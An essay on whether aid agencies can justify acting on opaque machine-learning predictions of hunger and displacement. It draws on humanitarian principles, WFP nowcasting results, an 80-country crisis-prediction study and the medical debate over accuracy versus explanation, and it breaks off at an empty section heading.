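# Explicability of humanitarian AI: whether opaque predictions can be justified when lives depend on them

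## Opaque predictions and the principles of humanitarian work

Aid organisations increasingly use machine-learning models, programs that learn rules from past data, to predict where people will go hungry, which rivers will flood and where families fleeing violence will go. Many of these models are opaque, meaning that neither the people who act on a prediction nor the people it affects can follow how the model got from the data to the result. In an invented case, an agency has food for one more convoy before the rains close the roads, and two districts need it. Fighting has kept aid workers out of both since the spring, so nobody has weighed a child or questioned a household in either. A model ranks the northern district first, with no explanation.

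The head of operations may be right to send the trucks north. But the elders of the southern district, the donor who paid for the food, and the officer at the checkpoint will ask why, and the agency can tell them only that a program ranked the north higher.

### What the principles require

Humanitarian actors are the organisations and people who bring help in wars and disasters. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence in 2025* (2025), a survey report from a training body for aid workers, applies the term to UN agencies, charities, civil society groups, governments and local communities. Most established organisations say they follow the four principles of humanity, neutrality, impartiality and independence. The Red Cross movement proclaimed all four in 1965 as part of a longer list. The UN General Assembly endorsed the first three in 1991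 and added independence about twelve years later.

Humanity means relieving suffering and respecting the dignity of those who suffer. Impartiality means giving help according to need alone, starting with the most urgent cases, regardless of nationality, race, religion, class or politics. An organisation is neutral if it takes no side in the fighting or in political controversy, and independent if it keeps its decisions free from the influence of governments, armies and commercial interests. A further rule, "do no harm", means that aid must not itself injure people, as it would if a list of recipients reached a militia that was hunting some of them.

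An unexplained ranking strains impartiality more than any other humanitarian principle. In *Lost in digital translation*, Devidal (2024), a policy adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, treats impartiality as something an organisation has to demonstrate. Aid workers must be able to explain how their response is in proportion to need, including why they meet some needs and leave others. The agency with the convoy cannot give the southern elders that explanation, even though its choice may be impartial.

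The choice may also be wrong without anyone noticing. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's May 2026 guide, *Ethical AI use and decision-making in humanitarian work*, lists people who are often missing from the data: satellite images can miss informal settlements, mobile phone records underrepresent women and older people, and official registers omit people outside the official system. Suppose the hungriest people in the southern district are displaced families in makeshift shelters that the images don't pick up. The model would then rank the south too low. A staff member who knew the area might catch the mistake if they saw the reasons for the ranking, but the ranking alone would look the same as a sound one.

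Opaque predictions also threaten neutrality and independence, mostly by affecting how an agency is seen. If the north is rebel territory, an officer on the government side will naturally suspect the agency of taking sides, and the agency has no reasons to offer in reply. Devidal points out that aid organisations must be seen to be neutral as well as be neutral, and that choosing between an American, a Chinese and a European technology supplier increasingly looks like a political decision, especially when the supplier also serves an army in the conflict. Not every aid group claims neutrality, and some openly take sides, but hardly any would admit to feeding less hungry people first.

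Devidal worries that digital tools undermine the principle of humanity by distancing aid workers from the people they serve and turning those people into data points. This objection is serious in most settings, but weaker in a district that no aid worker can enter, where the agency would have neither data nor contact without the tools. An opaque model may also make it harder to follow the principle of "do no harm", because if the convoy goes to the wrong district, the agency needs to find the cause before it sends the next one and may be unable to.

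### What aid organisations predict

The most familiar use of prediction is early warning, which estimates weeks or months ahead which places will face hunger, flood or epidemic. *Harnessing the potential of artificial intelligence for humanitarian action* (2022) describes a model that the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, built to forecast food insecurity in conflict zones, where ordinary data collection is difficult. Some models of this kind produce what specialists call a nowcast, an estimate of current conditions in places where nobody has measured them.

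A prediction can also release money. In anticipatory action, an organisation agrees a plan in advance and pays out once a forecast passes a set value, the trigger, without waiting for the disaster. The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies runs one such programme, Forecast-based Financing, which uses weather data and market analysis to decide when and where to send funds. Project Jetson, from the UN refugee agency, forecasts forced displacement in Somalia using river levels, rainfall, market prices, money sent home by relatives abroad and the agency's own records. Household targeting uses a formula to score each registered family on characteristics such as its size, the ages of its members and any disabilities, and the score decides who gets cash.

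According to the same article, predictive systems had done best at early warning and short-term forecasts as of 2022. It also cautioned that models based on past data can miss changes in people's behavior or surroundings. During the COVID-19 pandemic, most AI models gave doctors little useful help, partly because their data were poor and predated the disease.

Household scores concern individual families, so they need personal data. A mistake falls on one family, which can at least compare itself with its neighbours and, where a complaints channel exists, object. Early warnings, triggers and displacement forecasts usually concern areas, such as a district, a river basin or a border crossing, and need no names. But one error affects everybody in the area, and an average can conceal a starving village inside a district that is coping. The convoy ranking is a prediction about areas. Most predictions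 for closed-off places must be, because an agency that cannot get in seldom has a reliable register of households.

The common measure of hunger is the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a five-phase scale maintained by a partnership of UN agencies, charities and intergovernmental bodies.

| Phase | Name | Condition of households |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal | They meet their food and other basic needs without unusual measures |
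| 2 | Stressed | They eat just enough, but go without some other essentials |
| 3 | Crisis | They have gaps in their food, or fill them by selling what they need to earn a living |
| 4 | Emergency | They have large gaps, with very high malnutrition and excess deaths, or stave these off by desperate measures |
| 5 | Catastrophe or famine | They have almost no food; starvation, destitution and death are evident |

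Phase 3 is the point at which people need urgent help. Analysts from several organisations meet, weigh the available evidence on diet, livelihoods, malnutrition and deaths, and agree on a phase. They give an area the worst phase that at least 20% of its people have reached. "Famine" has a stricter test: at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food, about 30% of young children are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day from hunger alone or combined with disease.

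Suppose a quarter of the northern district's 40,000 people are in phase 4, and 18% of the southern district's 400,000. Under the 20% rule, the north is in phase 4 and the south, at worst, in phase 3, even though 10,000 people are in phase 4 in the north and 72,000 in the south. Ranking the districts by phase would send the convoy north, while ranking them by the number of people in phase 4 would send it south. A head of operations therefore needs to know which ranking a model used to understand the list it produced.

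### Training and testing a model

To build a model like the one behind the convoy ranking, developers start with a large table in which each row describes one district in one past month. The columns hold inputs, such as the price of grain, the number of violent incidents and the rainfall, and the last column holds the outcome that surveyors or analysts recorded. In a typical method, the program starts with arbitrary settings, calculates a prediction for every row and measures how far the predictions are from the recorded outcomes. It then changes the settings slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process many times. The settings at the end of training determine how the model turns inputs into predictions, so no person writes that rule.

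With few enough settings, a person can read the rule. Imagine that training ends with this one:

score = 0.5 × price + 0.3 × violence − 0.2 × rainfall

Each input is the distance from its normal level, and a higher score means more hunger. In the north, prices are 2 units above normal, violence is 1 above and rainfall is 1 below, so the score is 1.0 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5. In the south, prices are 1 above, violence is 2 above and rainfall is normal, so the score is 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1. The north scores 0.4 higher, and anyone can see why. Higher food prices add 0.5 to the gap and lower rainfall adds 0.2, while the worse violence in the south reduces it by 0.3. An aid worker who learns that the northern grain price was a typing error can tell immediately that the ranking may be wrong.

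A model this simple is called interpretable because a person can follow its whole calculation. Many models in use are far larger. One common type adds up the results of hundreds of decision trees, each a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. Deep learning passes the inputs through layers of artificial neurons, with thousands or millions of settings. In such models, a price rise may push the score up in one month and down in another, depending on a dozen other inputs, and no short list of additions and subtractions describes the rule.

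Developers test large and small models the same way. They hold back some of the data during training, often the most recent years, and then compare the model's predictions for those cases with what happened. They do this because a flexible model can closely fit the quirks of its training data and still predict badly. Suppose 20 of 100 held-back cases turned into a crisis, and the model gave 25 warnings, of which 15 were right. Its precision, the share of warnings that were right, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Its recall, the share of real crises that it warned of, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Which figure matters more depends on whether it is worse to send a convoy that isn't needed or to miss a famine.

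A good test result holds only for cases that resemble the data held back for testing. *AI for humanitarian action*, a paper that grew out of consultations by the UN's data-innovation initiative, Global Pulse, cautions that many models transfer poorly to new settings and behave unpredictably on data unlike their training data. Districts that surveyors cannot enter contribute no data for either training or testing.

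### Where opacity comes from

In *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical skill, and mathematical complexity.

Secrecy makes a prediction opaque when, for example, an agency buys its hunger rankings from a company whose contract keeps the inputs and the formula confidential. Suppliers play a large part in bringing AI into aid organisations. *Buyer beware*, which presents research by the digital rights group Access Now based on more than 70 interviews, describes algorithmic systems as arriving mostly "by the backdoor", through staff who use chatbots on their own initiative and through features that technology companies add to products an organisation already has. An agency might also withhold a model's inputs to protect people. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy warns that separate reports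 of place and time can together reveal where a vulnerable community is.

A system can be opaque to people who lack the skill to understand it, even when nothing about it is secret. For example, a university might give a small national charity the complete code of a flood model when nobody at the charity can read code. This situation is probably common. In the survey behind the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence* (2026), 3% of respondents considered themselves expert users of AI, and even an expert user of chatbots may be unable to read a statistical model.

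Complexity makes predictions opaque in a different way. A neural network might estimate hunger from satellite images by performing millions of small multiplications on the brightness of pixels. The chief data scientist has the code, the data and the training to understand both, and could recompute the northern district's score by hand in a few years. But this would not give the southern elders the kind of reason they want, because no step in the calculation corresponds to "food is expensive" or "the harvest failed".

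Humanitarian work also produces functional opacity, in which the people at the operational end of a system cannot see into it or control it, although others can. Analysts at headquarters know the hunger model's inputs and can rerun it without the suspect grain price. The field coordinator, who must face the elders, receives a map with one district in red and the other in orange. This can happen with a formula as simple as the three-term score above.

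Of these sources of opacity, only complexity is inherent in the mathematics. A purchasing contract can require disclosure, a charity can hire or borrow a statistician, and headquarters can send the coordinator the inputs along with the map. An agency should therefore find out whether its model is a black box before calling it one. Much of the opacity in aid work may be removable simply by asking for the missing information. Even complexity is partly a choice, since somebody decided to use a neural network instead of a short formula, though the network may provide accuracy that the formula could not.

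### Explicability and related terms

In AI ethics, the idea that people are entitled to more than a bare result is called explicability. Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, compared the AI principles that various organisations had published and found that four principles long familiar from medical ethics covered much of their content: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy and justice. They argued that AI needed explicability as a fifth principle, combining intelligibility, which answers the question "how does it work?", and accountability, which answers the question "who is responsible for the way it works?"

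The medical principles closely resemble those of aid work. Non-maleficence means the same as "do no harm", and justice overlaps with impartiality. Explicability has no counterpart among the humanitarian principles, but they depend on it, because an agency that cannot find out how a ranking is produced has trouble telling whether the ranking is impartial.

Intelligibility and accountability can each exist without the other. If the head of operations signs the convoy order and agrees to answer for it, someone is accountable even though nobody knows why the north came first. Conversely, everyone may be able to see how a published formula works, but it may have passed through so many hands that no one will take responsibility for it. Aid projects are prone to this second problem. *AI for humanitarian action* lists the parties that a single project may involve, among them funders, foreign governments,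 international organisations, contractors, private vendors, local authorities and data collectors, and asks which of them is ultimately responsible for a discriminatory result. Signing a form is easy, and full accountability also requires someone to put the harm right.

Three neighbouring words cause confusion, and writers do not use them consistently; some treat explicability and explainability as the same thing.

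An agency is transparent if it discloses that it uses a model, who built it, what data it was built on, and perhaps the code itself. It could publish every setting of a neural network without helping the southern elders understand the model's predictions.

Interpretability belongs to the model. The three-term score has it and the neural network does not.

Explainability is the ability to give an account of a result. Opaque models can be explainable too, because a separate method can produce the account afterwards. SHAP, a widely used method of this kind, divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs, assigning one amount to price and another to rainfall, for example. The output closely resembles the additions and subtractions for the three-term score. But those were the model's own calculation, whereas SHAP's figures come from a second calculation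 about the model, so how far one can rely on them is a separate question.

### How widely aid organisations use AI

Aid workers have taken up AI much faster than their employers have. In January 2026, the Humanitarian Leadership Academy and the non-profit Data Friendly Space collected 1,729 survey responses from more than 120 countries. Some 95% of respondents had used AI tools for work and 75% used them daily or weekly, but only 9% said that their organisation had integrated AI widely, and 23% that it had a formal AI policy. Staff at local organisations were the heaviest daily users, but only 13% of them reported a policy, against 39% at UN agencies. Across all respondents, 54% believed that AI had led to better decisions, compared with 38% in the partners' first survey, which drew 2,539 people in mid-2025.

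These figures are probably too high. Respondents chose to take part, and the Humanitarian Leadership Academy acknowledged in 2025 that recruiting through the partners' networks had likely favoured people comfortable with technology. The report also discloses that Data Friendly Space owns an AI platform for the sector.

They also mostly concern uses other than prediction. Respondents mainly used commercial chatbots to write, translate and summarise, and fewer than 10% used AI for coding, machine learning, forecasting or satellite imagery. These figures don't measure how much depends on forecasts, though, because a handful of analysts with one hunger model can redirect food for a million people, while thousands of their colleagues use a chatbot to tidy up reports.

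Shrinking budgets are one reason to expect more such models. Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* describes AI as "the technology of humanitarian austerity", attractive to organisations that face growing needs with less money. Funding cuts also threaten the supply of data. The UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data reports in *The State of Open Humanitarian Data 2026* that 68% of crisis data across 22 humanitarian operations was available and up to date, down from 74% the year before. The Centre considers the drop marginal given the size of the cuts.

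## Predicting hunger where no one can survey it

The cuts have already reduced the number of interviews on which hunger assessments depend. The World Food Programme (WFP) held 1.1 million household interviews in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025, according to the *Global Report on Food Crises 2026* (2026), a yearly count of people in food crises by WFP and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). FAO's interviews fell from about 170,000 to 118,000. Center for Global Development's *The Coming Humanitarian Data Drought* (2026), an article co-written by WFP's head of food security analysis, reports that WFP teams now survey households once a year instead of twice. Only 18 WFP offices ran real-time monitoring, a continuous survey done mostly by phone, in 2025, down from 35 in 2022.

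Governments in West Africa grade hunger with the Cadre Harmonisé, a regional system compatible with the IPC, and most used to do so twice a year. The World Bank's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* (2026) cites preliminary reports that only two of 18 countries could support the March 2026 analysis with data newly collected on the ground. *Results of the updated projected situation of acute food and nutritional insecurity* (2026), the official statement from CILSS, the region's drought-control body, lists four countries that made a new analysis: Gambia, Senegal, Chad and, for nine of its states, Nigeria. Twelve reused their projections from the previous autumn, and Burkina Faso and Guinea-Bissau had no valid analysis. CILSS projected that 54.8 million people would be in phase 3 or worse from June to August 2026, including 14.2 million in the twelve countries that reused projections.

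When countries drop out of the data, hunger can seem to fall. FAO and WFP selected 65 countries and territories for their 2026 report and found usable data for 47, the fewest in ten years. The number of people in phase 3 or worse went down from 296 million to 266 million, mainly because fewer countries were in the count, while their share of the population analysed rose slightly, from 22.7% to 22.9%. The agencies blame lack of money, low priority and trouble getting permission to collect or share data. A ministry that refuses a permit can close a district to surveyors as effectively as a front line can. The World Bank estimates that the countries without usable data had 44 million people in crisis, out of 335 million across all 65. (Its article also says that nearly one in three people in crisis-affected areas were outside official monitoring, but these figures give about one in eight.)

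Agencies have kept more of their surveys going in the worst crises than elsewhere. The Centre for Humanitarian Data found that they moved their remaining staff to the most severe emergencies in 2025. It also found that the availability of up-to-date food security data rose by 14% that year, because the West African results came out on time. But many of the Centre's partners expected fewer surveys and smaller samples in 2026. Even in Sudan, where there was famine, fewer than half of the child malnutrition surveys planned for 2025 took place.

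### How a model fills the gap

A model that fills these gaps starts from the same kind of table as the convoy ranking. The last column, for the measured level of hunger, is blank for closed-off districts, but developers can fill in many of the other columns remotely. Satellites measure rainfall and the greenness of fields, traders and market monitors report prices, and conflict databases record reported attacks and deaths.

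The developers train and test the model on the rows with a survey result, then run it on the rows without one and use its output in place of the missing survey. This works only if the inputs relate to hunger in the same way in surveyed and unsurveyed districts. Suppose that when grain prices doubled in surveyed districts, 15 more households in every hundred were usually hungry. The model will add about 15 in an unsurveyed district too, even if the market there has shut and nobody can buy grain at the recorded price.

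Cameroon made no new Cadre Harmonisé analysis in the spring of 2026, but its agriculture ministry used a model to estimate that 4.5 million people, or 15% of the population, were in at-risk areas in March, including 1.8 million in conflict zones (MINADER, 2026). The model, a World Bank approach called the Joint Monitoring Report, draws on open data, including conflict events and displacement. The reused autumn projection for Cameroon gave 2.9 million people in phase 3 or worse by the summer. The ministry counted everyone in an at-risk area, while the projection counted only the people expected to be in crisis. The two numbers are therefore compatible, but a donor who saw both could easily think they conflicted.

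Such estimates already influence funding. In February 2026, the Joint Monitoring Report supported the first activation of Somalia's preparedness plan, which released $50 million from one of the World Bank's crisis funds, according to the bank.

### The World Food Programme's nowcasts

For several years, WFP has used a nowcasting model to estimate how many people eat too little in places where it has no current survey. WFP's researchers trained the model on survey results from 78 countries, collected between 2006 and mid-2021. The surveys ask how many days in the past week a household ate staples, beans, vegetables, meat and other foods, and more nutritious foods count for more in the results. The model's inputs included food price spikes, inflation, exchange rates, rainfall, vegetation, deaths in attacks on civilians, and national figures such as income per person. They also included the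 result of an earlier survey where one existed.

The model is an opaque type that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. The researchers trained 100 versions on different random samples of the data, took the middle estimate and used the spread of the others to measure uncertainty. They also measured how much of the variation between places and dates the model explained, where 100% is a perfect match and 0% is no better than always guessing the average.

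| Information used | Variation in food consumption explained |
|---|---|
| Weather and vegetation only | 14% |
| Last survey result only | 51% |
| National income and undernourishment only | up to 66% |
| All inputs except the last survey result | 74% |
| All inputs | 81% |

The versions with and without an earlier survey used somewhat different test data, so small gaps between the rows mean little. Still, without an earlier survey, most of the model's success came from two national figures that change once a year. These figures help it tell Somalia from Indonesia, but they are the same for every district in a country, so they cannot help an agency choose between northern and southern districts.

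The researchers also compared the model with phone surveys from August and September 2021. About 44% of its estimates were within five percentage points of the survey figure. The model put the share of people eating too little below 40% when it was really above in about 8% of cases, and made the opposite mistake in 2%, so it missed severe hunger almost four times as often as it falsely reported it. Errors were most likely when the inputs were unlike those in the training data. The researchers therefore advised following up a worrying nowcast with a quick survey and further analysis before acting on it, which may not be possible in a district that nobody can enter.

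By 2024 WFP had nowcasts in 56 countries without real-time monitoring. It was piloting forecasts, which look 30 to 90 days ahead, in only five countries, all with real-time monitoring. These forecasts need a running series of measurements to extend. *Forecasting trends in food security with real time data*, by Herteux, Raeth and colleagues, for example, uses WFP's monitoring data to forecast 60 days ahead in Mali, Nigeria, Syria and Yemen. When an office stops its phone survey, the country loses the basis for a forecast and has only a nowcast, whose most recent survey result gets older every month.

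In April 2026 WFP released a new version of HungerMap Live, its online hunger map. UN Geneva's *New food alert platform helps humanitarians combat hunger* (2026) reports that the map covers more than 50 countries. It includes AI-assisted forecasts for 16 countries with catastrophic hunger, with modelling support from Google. In the same announcement, WFP said that its data footprint had shrunk by 25% in a year. The Center for Global Development article reports that work with Google Research lets WFP forecast households' food consumption 30 days ahead "with 95 percent accuracy", but doesn't define accuracy. If diets in most places barely change within a month, a forecast that repeats today's figures might also score well.

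### A test across 80 countries

*Predicting acute food crises and discovering actionable drivers with causal machine learning* (Machefer, Ronco et al., 2026) is the widest test so far of whether models can predict food crises. It uses monthly data on 80 countries from 2007 to 2024, with 83 inputs on weather and crops, conflict, prices and the economy, disasters, population and household food consumption. The outcomes to be predicted are food insecurity grades, which the IPC and Cadre Harmonisé had given to districts in only 49 of the countries. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), a US-funded body that uses a comparable scale, had graded districts in 28. FEWS NET grades were missing from 81% of the rows and IPC or Cadre Harmonisé grades from 87%, partly because neither system grades the same country every month.

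The researchers used the models to predict which districts would be in phase 3 or worse, which would be in phase 4 or worse, and which would deteriorate into a crisis or deeper into one. They made each prediction three, six and nine months ahead. To imitate real use, they trained the models on past months, tested them on the next four, then moved forward in time and repeated the process.

Two of the six model types, a single decision tree and logistic regression, were simple. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum like the three-term score into a probability. The other four model types were much harder to follow and consistently did better.

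Two of the complex models could also handle missing inputs, whereas the three-term score cannot be calculated without a price. During training, a program that builds decision trees can check whether districts with no recorded price mostly turned out like those with expensive grain or like those with cheap grain. It then sends later districts with no price down the matching branch. With such models, the researchers could keep rows that lacked up to a fifth of their inputs, which doubled the number of countries from 14 to 28 in a typical round of training on IPC and Cadre Harmonisé grades.

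The main measure was PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A model gives each district a probability of crisis, and an agency has to choose the probability at which it issues a warning. With a higher cut-off, the agency raises fewer false alarms but misses more crises. The curve plots precision (the share of warnings that are right) against recall (the share of crises that get a warning) for every possible cut-off. The area under it sums up how well the model ranks districts by risk.

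Suppose a model ranks ten districts by risk, and the two that fall into crisis are first and fourth on its list. An agency that warned only the first district would have a precision of 1 out of 1. To catch the second crisis, it would have to warn four districts, and its precision would fall to 2 out of 4. The average of these two precisions, 0.75, is roughly the PR-AUC. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about the same as the share of districts in crisis, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how common crises are.

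The models beat random ranking by 15 to 50 percentage points at predicting phase 3 or worse, measured against the IPC and Cadre Harmonisé grades, and they did about as well nine months ahead as three. They had a much smaller lead over the simple assumption that every district would stay as it was at its last assessment, which was right 84% of the time, compared with 87% for the best model. Against the FEWS NET grades, both were right 90% of the time. The models were better mainly at ranking districts and attaching probabilities, which helps an agency with one convoy decide where to send it, but they should not be expected to identify crises that the last report missed.

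Checking the last report is possible only where one exists. Machefer and colleagues also trained models without the previous assessment, to test how well they would perform where none was available. In the models that can handle missing data, no performance measure fell by more than seven percentage points. This is the best evidence for using prediction where surveys have stopped.

This result is weaker evidence for places that nobody has ever assessed. The researchers split their data by date, so a district in the test could also be in the training data for earlier years. The model might then have been able to identify the district from its population and usual rainfall, and base its prediction on the district's past. The researchers also kept survey results on diets and coping as inputs where they existed, and left out rows missing more than a fifth of their inputs. A district that has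 been sealed off for years may be missing far more than a fifth. The seven-point figure therefore applies best to a district whose latest assessment is late.

Results also differed widely between countries. These are for one of the models that tolerate missing data, predicting phase 3 or worse three months ahead:

| Country | Share of cases in crisis | PR-AUC | Gain over random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
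| Haiti | 99.6% | 1.000 | 0.004 |
| South Sudan | 94.8% | 0.979 | 0.031 |
| Sudan | 51.8% | 0.771 | 0.253 |
| Somalia | 35.1% | 0.682 | 0.331 |
| Burkina Faso | 21.8% | 0.602 | 0.384 |
| Nigeria | 9.2% | 0.429 | 0.337 |
| Chad | 6.8% | 0.104 | 0.036 |
| Guinea-Bissau | 3.3% | 0.018 | −0.015 |

The perfect score for Haiti is almost worthless as evidence of the model's skill, because nearly every Haitian district was in crisis every time and anyone could have predicted that. Nigeria's score is more than four times what random ranking would achieve, but it is still too low to rely on. Even at the best cut-off, which the researchers picked with hindsight, precision and recall could not both be above 46%. An agency that balanced the two would miss more than half of the crises, and more than half of its warnings would be false. A shortage of data is an unlikely explanation, because Nigeria had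 over 11,000 test cases. Nigeria also has about two-thirds of the people in crisis in the region that CILSS covers.

Machefer and colleagues attribute most of the differences between countries to how common crises are. That can't fully explain the result for Nigeria, where the same type of model scored 0.691 against the FEWS NET grades even though those grades included fewer crises. The score also depends on whose judgement the model has to match.

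None of the models could reliably predict emergencies or escalations, which are what an aid agency most needs to know about in advance. Both were rare, making up less than 5% of cases in half of the test periods, so the models had few examples to learn from. (If 30 of 1,000 districts have an emergency, a model that never predicts one is 97% accurate.) The researchers concentrated on phase 3 for the rest of the study, including when they compared the inputs the models relied on with the probable causes of hunger.

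### The case for keeping models to data-rich work

*Responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine learning for food security* (Anderson, Becker-Reshef and colleagues, *Nature Food*, August 2026) makes the main argument against predicting hunger directly in such places. It recommends using AI selectively and under expert oversight. It recommends AI for the parts of early warning with plentiful, regular data, such as climate forecasts and satellite monitoring of crops. Where data are irregular and come from many kinds of source, it proposes using AI to gather and organise information about people's livelihoods faster, and leaving the forecast to an analyst who is accountable for it. Two of the 15 authors, Machefer and Michele Meroni, also worked on the 80-country study, so the argument comes partly from people who build such models.

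The University of Maryland's *AI can help predict food crises, experts advise caution* gives an example from East Africa in 2022. Some households there were in the most extreme phase of hunger, but the representative survey data didn't show it. Analysts knew the weaknesses of the hunger scale behind the data, so they also looked at reports of household debt, livestock sales and the condition of the animals, and recognised the severity early. A model trained to match the survey figures would have had no data on the condition of the animals and no way to detect that the figures were wrong.

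The example is persuasive about places with too little data, but less so about places with almost none, because somebody had to see those cattle. In a besieged district, an analyst may have only a few phone calls, accounts from people who have fled, and the same satellite images that the model uses. Expert assessments also contain mistakes. But an analyst can still use whatever information turns up. If a trader reports that families are eating seed grain, the analyst can revise the assessment that afternoon, whereas a model with fixed inputs could not use the report.

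Anderson and colleagues' alternative also needs money. AI can digitise old farm reports or search decades of FEWS NET reports for a situation like the present one, but someone must then read the results, and the cuts that make prediction attractive are also removing analysts. Continuing to collect data would not be very expensive, since all of WFP's surveys and other data collection cost about $30 million a year.

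### Data missing because of war

Suppose a country has 100 districts and surveyors reach only 80 because fighting has closed the other 20. If 15 of the closed districts are in crisis, compared with 20 of the open ones, the surveys show a crisis in 25% of districts when the true figure is 35%. The 80 districts would give a fair picture of the whole country if the missing 20 had been chosen at random, but fighting closed districts that were more likely to be in crisis.

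A model can sometimes correct for this. If the closed districts are hungrier because of violence, and some open districts have suffered similar violence, the model can learn from the open ones how hungry a violent district tends to be. Statisticians call such data "missing at random", although the gaps are random only among districts with the same recorded inputs.

The correction fails if closed districts differ from open ones in ways that the inputs don't capture. In a siege, for example, the checkpoints that turn back surveyors also turn back grain trucks, so the missing data and the hunger share a cause. If surveyors never get into besieged districts, the training data won't show the effects of a siege, and the model will treat a besieged district like an open one with similar rainfall and prices. Testing won't expose the mistake, because besieged districts are missing from the test data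 too.

War also removes input data, and the way developers fill the gaps can make the problem worse. Machefer and colleagues used two conflict databases and entered zero where there was no record, though for one database they did this only from the date it began covering the country. They filled missing prices with earlier or later values, or with the national average. These choices are ordinary and probably harmless in peaceful places, where no record of an attack usually means there was no attack.

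The three-term score shows how missing data could hide hunger. Suppose a third district is under siege, with prices 4 units above normal, violence 3 above and rainfall normal. Its score should be 2.0 + 0.9 = 2.9, well above the north's 1.5 and the south's 1.1. But then the market stops reporting and the phone network goes down, so nobody outside hears of the attacks. If the developers fill in the national average price, 1 unit above normal, and no extra violence, the score drops to 0.5 and the hungriest of the three districts ranks last.

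A model that tolerates missing data would not prevent this, because once a gap is recorded as zero, the model treats it as data. Real blanks can also mislead it. WFP has stopped monitoring some areas because it considers them less vulnerable, so a model trained on recent data could learn to associate blanks with lower risk, even though a blank from a district closed by fighting suggests higher risk.

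Warring parties can also distort the information that remains. WorldPop's *Experts call for "human-in-the-loop" AI to safeguard global food security*, from the research institute of one of Anderson's co-authors, warns that data from conflict areas are often sparse or deliberately altered by parties to the conflict. A government that is starving a rebel area has a reason to refuse surveys and report normal prices, and an armed group that takes a cut of food aid has a reason to exaggerate the number of displaced families. If either learns which figures trigger funding, it has more reason to falsify them. Human analysts can be fooled too, but they can ask who supplied a number and what that person stood to gain.

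Satellite data on rainfall and vegetation are hard for a militia to fake and keep arriving during a war. But in WFP's tests, weather and vegetation explained only 14% of the variation in food consumption. A field can look green from space even when people are too afraid to harvest it.

### Whether prediction is weakest where it is needed most

Agencies need predictions most where they have no surveys. Food Security Portal's *Measuring the state of global food insecurity* (2026) reports that low-income and crisis-affected countries are the least likely to run surveys. These are often the places where inputs are missing or falsified and training data are least representative. The World Bank, which builds hunger models itself, warns that no algorithm can make up for not knowing whether or where conditions are changing.

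In the 80-country test, however, the models scored well in South Sudan, reasonably well in Sudan, and poorly in Chad and Guinea-Bissau, where crises were rare, so their accuracy didn't simply fall as crises deepened. Long wars tend to keep the same districts hungry for years, which makes phase 3 easy to predict. A model can probably be trusted when it predicts crisis in a district in the middle of such a war, but the agency will usually know that already. It is harder to predict which of those districts is about to get much worse, and the models failed to do this even where assessors had been able to work.

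A fair judgement also depends on what the agency would use instead. In much of West Africa in spring 2026, the alternative was a projection from the previous autumn. A model that uses current rainfall and prices could well improve on that projection in a district where the survey is merely late. Machefer and colleagues' results support using a model there, but there is no comparable evidence for a district under siege.

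Both districts in the convoy example have been closed since the spring, and both are probably in phase 3 or worse. The head of operations could reasonably accept a model's prediction of that. But the decision to send the only convoy north depends on which district is closer to phase 4, and no model in the 80-country study could reliably predict this.

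## The argument that accuracy can replace explanation

If the head of operations sends the convoy north on the model's ranking alone, the defence will probably run like this:

1. If the agency waits, people will die whom the convoy could have saved.
2. The agency cannot get better evidence in time.
3. The prediction is accurate enough for the decision.
4. So the agency is justified in acting on the prediction, even though nobody can explain it.

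Waiting is more likely to kill people, and better evidence is less likely to exist, in a besieged district than in a peaceful one. An agency still shouldn't assume that either claim is true, since telephoning a few dozen people who have fled may take only two days. The claim about accuracy is harder to establish where nobody can observe the outcome. Even if all three claims are true, the conclusion follows only if we also assume that an accurate prediction doesn't need a reason. Most of the philosophical debate about that assumption concerns hospitals.

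### The case from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London published a well-known defence of opaque medical systems in 2019. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) summarises his argument that doctors often lack a theory of why their treatments work, so it is unfair to demand one from a machine. A hospital that chooses a less accurate system because its staff can understand it will miss illnesses the opaque system would have caught.

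Doctors have often used treatments that work without knowing why. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies people's moods. Plausible explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because they believed this would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

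An engineer's explanation of why a bridge will stand is useful because engineers understand loads and materials almost completely. Predicting hunger is closer to medicine, where causes are only partly understood. Economists know that failed rains and rising prices make people hungrier, but they have no theory for working out how many families in the southern district will be in phase 4 by June. The southern elders might accept "the harvest failed" as a reason, even though it could be the wrong one.

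Doctors could rely on aspirin without a theory of how it worked because they had seen it work in patients like the ones they were treating. The comparison with medicine therefore supports using an opaque tool only for tasks on which it has been tested. Testing a hunger model in districts that surveyors can enter doesn't test it in districts they can't.

A tested prediction can also mislead people who use it for the wrong purpose. In a case that both sides cite, a neural network trained on the records of pneumonia patients rated those with asthma as less likely to die. The rating was correct because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept them alive. If a hospital had used the scores to decide who could go home, some asthmatic patients might have died. Supporters of interpretable models point out that a doctor who could read the rule would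 see that asthma lowered the predicted risk and would object. Defenders of accuracy reply that the network correctly predicted who dies under the usual care, and that hospitals should use it only for that purpose.

The argument that accuracy can replace explanation doesn't help an aid agency much. Suppose a district has received food every spring for ten years and has never gone beyond phase 3 on the IPC food insecurity scale. A model trained on that record will rate the district as fairly safe, and if the agency therefore sends the food elsewhere, it removes the aid that kept the district safe. The agency needs to know how hungry each district would get without food aid, which past data rarely show. Someone who could see that the model treated last year's aid as a good sign would at least have a chance of catching the mistake.

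### Reliability as a ground for belief

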